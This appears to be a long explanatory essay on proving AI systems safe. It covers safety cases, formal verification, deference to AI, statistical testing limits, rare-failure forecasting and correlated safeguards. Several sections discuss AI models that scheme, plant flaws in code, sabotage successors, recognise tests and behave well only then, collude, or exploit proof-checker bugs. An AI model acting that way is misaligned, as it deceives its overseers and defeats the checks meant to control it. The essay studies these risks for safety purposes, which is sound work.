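| The agent can't plant a flaw that reviewers would miss | Hiding a flaw is no harder in the practice code than in the real code, and the practice reviewers are no more careful | After training for this specific task, the agent got no flaws past reviewers in 300 attempts |
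| It won't gain this ability within three months | The developer won't retrain it or give it new tools | A fixed version of the model and a record of every tool it can use |
| It doesn't try to plant flaws | It can't tell practice tasks from real work, so it behaves the same way in both | No attempts in 5,000 practice tasks, and no mention of a test in its written reasoning |

A critic could accept all the evidence and still reject the case by disputing its arguments. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than they would in the eleventh week of real work. The agent may have recognised the practice tasks without writing that it had. The developer can take specific steps to address these objections. For instance, it could slip flaws into real work without warning the reviewers and see how many they catch. The evidence is also limited. An agent that succeeded 1%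 of the time would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the first claim couldn't support a limit of 0.1% without the other claims.

Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases like this are harder to write for AI than for an aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification, so its safety case stays valid until they change the design. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answers to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before. A developer may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it, and such a change to the research agent would undermine every row of the table.

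### What safety engineers would change

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by three safety assurance researchers at the University of York, says that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Its main complaint is that safety cases for alignment usually begin when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. A developer that declares a finished model safe because tests found nothing wrong has skipped most of the safety work.

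A strong guarantee would start with a list of hazards, made before training. The developer would remove each hazard if possible. Otherwise, the developer would make the harm less likely or less severe, then record the remaining risk and who has accepted it. For example, the training data is too large for the developer to remove every fact about chemical weapons, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This doesn't always work, so the developer adds training that makes the model reason about its safety rules before answering. Human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, and someone has to decide whether to accept that.

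For the research agent, the developer would have to explain how it trained the agent. If it had rewarded the agent for writing code that passed automated tests, for example, it would need to show that the agent hadn't learned to cheat on them. The developer would also keep a log of hazards and update the case until it retired the agent.

Feakins and colleagues also found basic mistakes in existing work. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument linking the two. Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which evaluators would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and because the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These seem weak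 reasons to drop the idea. Developers have a strong commercial incentive to overlook dangers, and a well-funded opponent might find some of them.

The criticism about timing is more convincing. A flaw that arises early in training may be hard to find in the finished model, so a record of the training is useful evidence. But better records won't show that a capable model isn't deceiving its testers. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that covers deception, and they have to rely on existing research for that part. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming. Whether a developer should accept it depends on what the model could do when it still schemed.

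British safety law requires a risk to be reduced until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this rule even where a system has a tiny chance of causing extinction, although they note that the harm would then seem to be infinite. No cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so the rule doesn't help much in that case, and someone would still have to choose a limit.

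### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for quantitative guarantees like those that societies expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. It cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

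Their approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, an AI might control the output of a power station. The world model describes how the voltage on the grid responds to each change, and the specification requires the voltage to stay between two limits. The AI proposes a plan for the next ten minutes, along with a proof that the voltage will stay within the limits for any demand in a stated range. If the proof is verified, the station carries out the plan. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over.

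A guarantee based on proof doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Systems* that even a superintelligence can't prove something false, and that people can check a proof on cheap, reliable hardware whatever the aims of the system that wrote it. Behaving well only when it recognised a test wouldn't help a deceptive model get a bad plan past a sound verifier.

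The proof covers only what the specification and the world model include. If the specification leaves out the temperature of the transformers, the AI could overheat them while keeping the voltage perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from an opaque simulator, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers have eleven levels, starting with no guarantee, and only the top three are strong enough. At the lowest of these three, the developer knows what share of possible situations it hasn't yet checked.

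They also show how an error in the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of avoiding any error is about 99% over 100 steps but only 61% over 5,000. Even a flawless proof can therefore lose much of its value over a long period.

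### Does the model match the world?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a guarantee of this kind only changes what the developer has to show, from the AI being safe to the world model being accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people study the threats directly.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing as an example. Before the landing, engineers used formal verification to make sure that bugs in the lander's own software wouldn't make it fail, but they had no guarantee that the landing itself would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

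Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be safe without being precise. It has to allow for everything that could happen, but it can also allow for things that couldn't. To guarantee that a virus won't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins might get it into a human cell, and reject the virus if so. They wouldn't need to predict the course of the disease. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, as Ammann acknowledges, and it would miss sequences that do harm in other ways. In the discussion under the post, Omohundro proposed something simpler, a DNA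 synthesis machine that makes only the sequences on an approved list. A proof could then show that an AI can't make the machine do anything else, but a panel of experts would still have to decide what goes on the list.

Ammann also addresses the problem of long periods. The main controller only has to keep the system in a state from which the backup controller could rescue it, so the verifier can work a few steps ahead. Monitors can also compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to the backup when the two diverge. One critic objected that a real guarantee wouldn't need monitors. This seems too harsh, because a guarantee that depends on an assumption is more useful if someone checks the assumption.

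Specifications are difficult to write because nobody has a complete formal definition of harm, and a rough substitute may fail when a capable AI searches for the best way to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of each part. For example, it is hard to define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian, but easier to require that a car doesn't hit anyone. Other AI systems could look for cases that the specification handles badly. People can at least read an explicit specification and argue about it, which is harder to do with values a model learned in training.

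Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended. It works best for systems scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

One commenter, who had turned down co-authorship of the original paper, complained that supporters cite narrow, well-understood uses when asked whether the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when asked why it matters. This objection is strong for the research agent, because its work is largely open-ended code and advice, and nobody can yet write a formal specification that rules out the agent misleading its colleagues.

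### Where the British programme stands

The main test of these ideas is a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only this way.

The plan has changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that a special team to train models for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile because general AI models were improving so quickly. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in the May 2026 edition of its *Safeguarded AI* thesis that £18 million has gone to mathematical tools instead. She also thinks international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society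 more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use. There is good precedent for this. In an earlier American military programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter carrying a crew. The firewall is more achievable than the original goal, but it is closer to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend than to a guarantee about what a powerful AI will do. Dalrymple's programme runs until the end of 2027.

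### What the machine-checked proofs of 2026 change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named the skilled labour of writing proofs as a major obstacle and hoped that AI would take over much of it, which it now has. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 mathematics papers the company released in October 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, followed in November. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that its author developed the proof with Claude and that it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

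The checkers have improved too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs in the small program that checks Lean proofs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers now have 36 checkers to compare, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Mathematicians used Breitner's checker on the Riemann proof.

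But mathematicians already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means. There is no such agreement about "this agent won't sabotage its successor", and translating ordinary language into formal language is error-prone even in mathematics. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that they didn't match. The Lean proof establishes its own formal statement, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. They also show that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose.

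Rules for AI agents have the same problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of such rules tend to be well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. Suppose a company's rule is that an agent must never destroy customer records without permission, but the formal version only forbids using the delete command without permission. An agent could overwrite every record with blanks, and a proof that it followed the formal rule would still be correct.

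Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specification and modelling. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for a company that sells verification, but Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Better world models may help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analysed and whose error can be measured. A reliable measurement of that error would supply the ε in the formula above, but the proposal is mostly a research plan for now.

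Developers can therefore prove properties today of software with a clear specification, and of some controllers in well-understood settings. They can also check an agent's actions as it works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that this is the only approach with demonstrated use in real products, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably get the agent to complete its task safely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that formal methods couldn't yet provide strong assurance about the general behaviour of the most capable models. The main reason still applies, even though proofs have become easier to produce.

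### Handing safety work to AI systems

If people can't write the specification or judge the safety case, they might ask AI systems to do it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt examines full deference, the most complete version of this idea. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as careless rivals, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks people may eventually have little choice, because they will be too slow to compete and won't be able to contain sufficiently capable systems.

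Before handing over to AI systems, developers would have to show that the systems aren't scheming and that they do good work on tasks nobody can check, such as judging whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable successor. Even a well-meaning system with poor judgement could advance capabilities too quickly and lose control of what it built. The systems would also have to keep accepting correction from people and stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while they learn new things and influence each other.

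Greenblatt suggests the abilities and judgement of the best human safety researchers as a reasonable target. He guesses that this would be enough, even though those researchers disagree about important questions.

The first systems wouldn't need to be perfect if they could improve the ones that followed. If each generation has 80% as many serious flaws as the last, about 11% of the flaws remain after ten generations. If each has 20% more, there are about six times as many after ten. Greenblatt is fairly confident that systems above some standard would keep improving in this way, but he doesn't know how hard that standard is to reach. His personal estimate is that the systems would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, assuming the difficult first step has gone well and they have about a month's lead over outside dangers.

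To prepare for that step, he would first rule out anything that could make tests misleading, including scheming, evaluation awareness and tampering with the training data. Developers would then test the systems' alignment and judgement, and improve both without overfitting to the tests. The essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, which Greenblatt considers a large part of the difficulty.

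The handover is itself a critical try, because people would no longer have safeguards that could hold if the systems turned out to be badly misaligned, and the systems would control the training that might otherwise correct them. An adviser's approval is also only as reliable as the adviser. Suppose one in ten new systems is dangerous, and an honest adviser approves all the safe ones and 5% of the dangerous ones. Its approval reduces the risk from 10% to about 0.6%. If there is also a 5% chance that the adviser is a schemer that approves everything, the risk after approval is about 1.1%, and roughly half of it comes from the possibility of scheming.

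Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He expects even these to work many times faster than people. He would much prefer more time, and considers a rushed handover hugely risky.

Developers can already defer to AI systems on particular tasks, such as searching logs or reviewing code, while people keep checking other work and make the strategic decisions. Nobody has shown that any current system meets the conditions for full deference. Greenblatt expects that developers in a hurry wouldn't be confident of meeting any particular standard and would hand over to AI systems once that seemed better than the alternatives, which could happen while the risk was still extreme.

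## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

If a failure would be irreversible, developers need good reason to think it is rare before they deploy the system. The most direct way to find out is to run the system many times and count the failures. How much they can learn this way depends partly on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task, and the failures are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

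(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a true rate above 3/n would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. After 300 clean trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 1%. A firm that can tolerate one failure in 200,000 tasks needs about 600,000 clean trials, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion.

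A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 billion trials in total. The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is exactly one in a billion, the system has only a 5% chance of completing three billion trials without a failure. If the rate is one in ten billion, the chance is 74%.

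Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that tests work well for common failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would almost certainly expose a model that complied with 1% of them. But a model that complied with one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a perfect score on it supports a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 700.

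Kaur also compares how much a clean run and a single failure should shift someone's belief between a given failure rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the clean run is the stronger evidence if the higher rate is 1%. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run.

Developers don't always publish what readers need for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts is the number of independent trials, and a reported 0% without a denominator may be a small rate rounded down.

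### What engineers learned from life-critical software

Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before it failed. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

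Butler and Finelli, of NASA, also asked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

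*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

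They give a simple rule for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting that long again. The same formula works for tasks. If an AI agent has completed a million tasks without a serious failure, and its developer plans to give it 100 million more, it has about a 1% chance of completing them all without one.

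Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then has to come from those reasons rather than from the tests. A developer might point out that its methods have produced a safe system every time so far. On similar assumptions, after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion.

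Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, possibly worse, and engineers can rule that out only by running the repaired system for a long time. AI developers retrain and replace their models every few months, so by the time a model has a long record without failures, people have usually stopped using it.

None of this shows that the software was unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew how reliable the switches were because many copies had been in use for a long time, and they couldn't have shown it beforehand.

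Some of these limits are looser for AI. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a system to a failure rate of one in a billion in 16 days if it handled only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Chatbots are also fairly quick to test, because each answer takes seconds and the developer can run many copies at once. People already send language models billions of queries a day, so a large company could run three billion short test conversations. It is much harder to run that many tests on an agent that works on one task for a week.

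Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about the test equipment and whatever decides if each answer is right. For language models, the judge is usually another model. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, three billion trials will produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check. If it can't recognise some kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind of failure. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit on what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and they reject the fixed numerical limit often attributed to them.

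### When the tests differ from real use

All these calculations are valid only if the test cases are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The problem is worse for language models, because people can ask them anything and some users try to make them fail.

Suppose a model passes a million trials, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million on its failure rate. Suppose also that the model always fails on one kind of request. If each trial has a one in ten million chance of containing such a request, the model has a 90% chance of passing every trial. But if these requests make up one in 1,000 real requests, the model will fail in real use about 300 times as often as the bound allows. More generally, Kaur notes that a clean test places no limit on failures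 in real use unless the developer can justify some assumption linking the two.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By a standard measure, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This difference may not matter much for deliberate attacks, since test prompts, unlike ordinary queries, are meant to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

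Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite each harmful question in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. They then estimated how often other models would answer them. For a question about making someone feel inferior, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in seven million. For its worst rewrite, the chance was about one in 700.

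Test prompts can also be too similar to count as separate trials. If a set of 2,100 prompts contains 25 variations on each template, and the model's responses to those variations are even slightly correlated, the set may provide only as much information as about 600 independent prompts. Kaur finds a related problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. That is a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt, but a reader can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

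*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including some about how results carry over to other settings.

Testers can learn more from each trial by searching for failures instead of sampling prompts at random. Kaur gives the example of a team of attackers that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure for distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. However, the team's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt builds on the last. The developer also has to measure the team's success rate on a model known to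 be unsafe, and Kaur says companies almost never report this figure.

### Tolerances in other industries

How rare a failure needs to be is a separate question from how rare a test can show it to be. Other industries have had to set numerical limits on how often failures may occur, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several examples. In American civil aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

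Littlewood and Strigini show where such a strict figure could come from. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the figure has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the figure excluded software faults. For those, the certification standard of the time relied on good development practice, which they thought was insufficient. So the figure isn't a precedent for proving that software is this reliable.

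Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands: unacceptable whatever the benefits, tolerable if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and so small that they are broadly acceptable. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many regulators, including the HSE, use one in a million a year as a threshold for the risk to an individual.

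Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to decide in advance the highest probability they will accept for a given amount of harm. They don't think anyone can estimate AI risks well enough to make such a risk threshold the only test for releasing a model. They suggest using it mainly to set capability thresholds, which developers can measure more easily. A developer would work out which abilities could push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

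Other industries' numbers may not suit AI, because a tolerance reflects an activity's benefits and the cost of making it safer, and AI may differ from every other industry in both. Existing numbers also vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Britain's threshold for an unacceptable risk is one in 10,000 a year when companies transport dangerous substances. Switzerland's is one in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. Many regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, so a number's popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

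A company that has to keep risk below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates, and with so little data on AI accidents, it can easily do so. Koessler and colleagues think regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. It is also unclear whether a company should count only the risk its model adds to the existing risk from competitors' models. If so, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

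Aviation measures failures per flight-hour and the nuclear industry measures them per reactor-year, but AI has no agreed equivalent. A limit of one failure in a billion tasks would permit 1,000 failures a year in a service that handles a trillion tasks a year, but only one failure per century in a service that handles ten million. It makes more sense to start from the number of irreversible events people would accept in a year and calculate the limit per task from that.

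### A worked example for three uses

The tolerable failure rate is

tolerated irreversible events per year ÷ (tasks per year × share of failures that are irreversible)

and dividing 3 by this rate gives the number of clean trials needed to show it. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the last two follow from them.

| Use | Tasks per year (assumed) | Share of failures that are irreversible (assumed) | Tolerated irreversible events per year (assumed) | Tolerable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
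|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Agent with credentials | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Agent doing AI research | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

For the chat assistant, an irreversible event might be a lasting injury to a user. For the agent with credentials, it might be the permanent loss of a company's records. For the research agent, it is unnoticed sabotage that leads to a catastrophe, which is why the tolerable number in the table is so low.

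The research agent handles the fewest tasks but needs by far the most testing. One way to see the difference is to compare the trials with the system's normal workload. The chat assistant would get through 30,000 tasks in about a second, and the agent with credentials would get through 300,000 in under three hours. The research agent would need 30 years to do 300 million. The number of tasks cancels out of this comparison, which gives

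years of normal use = 3 × irreversible share ÷ tolerated events per year

So deploying fewer copies of the research agent lowers the number of trials needed, but it doesn't shorten the testing relative to normal use.

These results depend heavily on the share of failures that are irreversible, which is the input developers know least about. They can't learn it from tests in which nothing fails. To avoid relying on a guess, they have to show directly that irreversible events are rare enough, which takes as many trials as if every failure were irreversible. The chat assistant then needs 30 billion trials, or about eleven days of normal use. The agent with credentials needs 300 million, or nearly four months. The research agent also needs 30 billion, which would take it 3,000 years.

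Normal use of the chat assistant can therefore provide the evidence, as long as someone recognises the harm and people can accept what occurs in the meantime. This fits the argument for releasing models and then fixing them. On these assumptions, neither testing nor cautious use can show that the risk from the research agent is low enough.

Even 300 million trials without a failure might not be enough, because a research agent's failures may not be independent. If a model has hidden aims and recognises when it is being tested, it can behave well in every trial. Kaur notes that adding trials can't solve this problem when a model follows one such strategy throughout.

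Developers can do more by changing the other numbers. If better review of the research agent's work cut the share of failures that are irreversible from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the tolerable failure rate would rise to one in a million, and three million trials would be enough to show that the agent meets it. But the developer would also have to show that the review works.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

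Researchers have also tried to estimate failure rates without waiting for the failures. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability.

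Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one, so the highest probability in a sample usually rises as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability you would expect among n queries, −ln(−ln p) tends to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

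For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 has about a one-in-460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. From this trend, a developer could predict that someone will get a harmful answer before anyone has.

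Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but misses harmful answers worded differently. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also used a small sample of system prompts to forecast how likely a model would be to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst prompt in a much larger set, and these forecasts were fairly accurate.

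A tenfold error may be acceptable if the alternative is knowing nothing, but it would matter a lot for a risk close to the limit. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a trillion real ones is a billionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the method should extend to much larger deployments, but they couldn't check this. They also assumed that real queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not hold once attackers adapt.

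Angell and colleagues developed a way to measure the elicitation probabilities themselves with less compute. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. For each harmful answer, they calculate how much less likely the original model would be to give it, and they reduce that answer's weight in the estimate by the same factor. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000.

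Angell and colleagues' method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed why asking once isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

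Their method needs access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on fairly small models giving single answers, not on agents. They also relied on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which is about models whose internals are hidden, notes that OpenAI's simulations of real deployment also become less precise for rarer events.

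These methods are most useful for a known kind of failure that the model already has a small chance of producing. They would work less well for a failure that appears only under a particular condition. If a model behaves perfectly until it gets access to its successor's training code, extrapolating from the worst queries in an ordinary sample won't predict that failure.

### Why safeguards may fail together

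Since developers can't show that one safeguard almost never fails, they often combine several that fail more often. Combining safeguards helps much less if they all fail in the same situations, as with Anthropic's four arguments against hidden misalignment. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

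Aircraft engineers had hoped to use this arithmetic for software. Several teams would write separate versions of a program, and the computer would use the output that most versions agreed on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One explanation, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams working separately fail on the same ones.

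Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't justify the assumption that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and would probably never see two versions fail at once. They might conclude that the versions are independent and calculate that the system is several hundred times safer than it is.

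AI safeguards could easily have weaknesses in common, because developers often build them from similar models and train them in similar ways. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
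| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

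The first three techniques (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) are the easiest to add to current training methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if models became deceptive early in training, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing one. They could also fail if training a model on a narrow bad habit made it misbehave more widely, or if a model generalised from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Growing capabilities threaten all three too. Human feedback stops working once models are too far beyond the people rating them, while the other two could fail if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the one supervising it. These two could also fail if models colluded.

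Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses in the table, but each is expensive or substantially reduces performance, so companies may not use them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

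Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it relies on their judgement. They also contradict their table when they write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion. More importantly, two techniques that could fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same task. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that all seven techniques miss. Still, the comparison gives a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar training methods.

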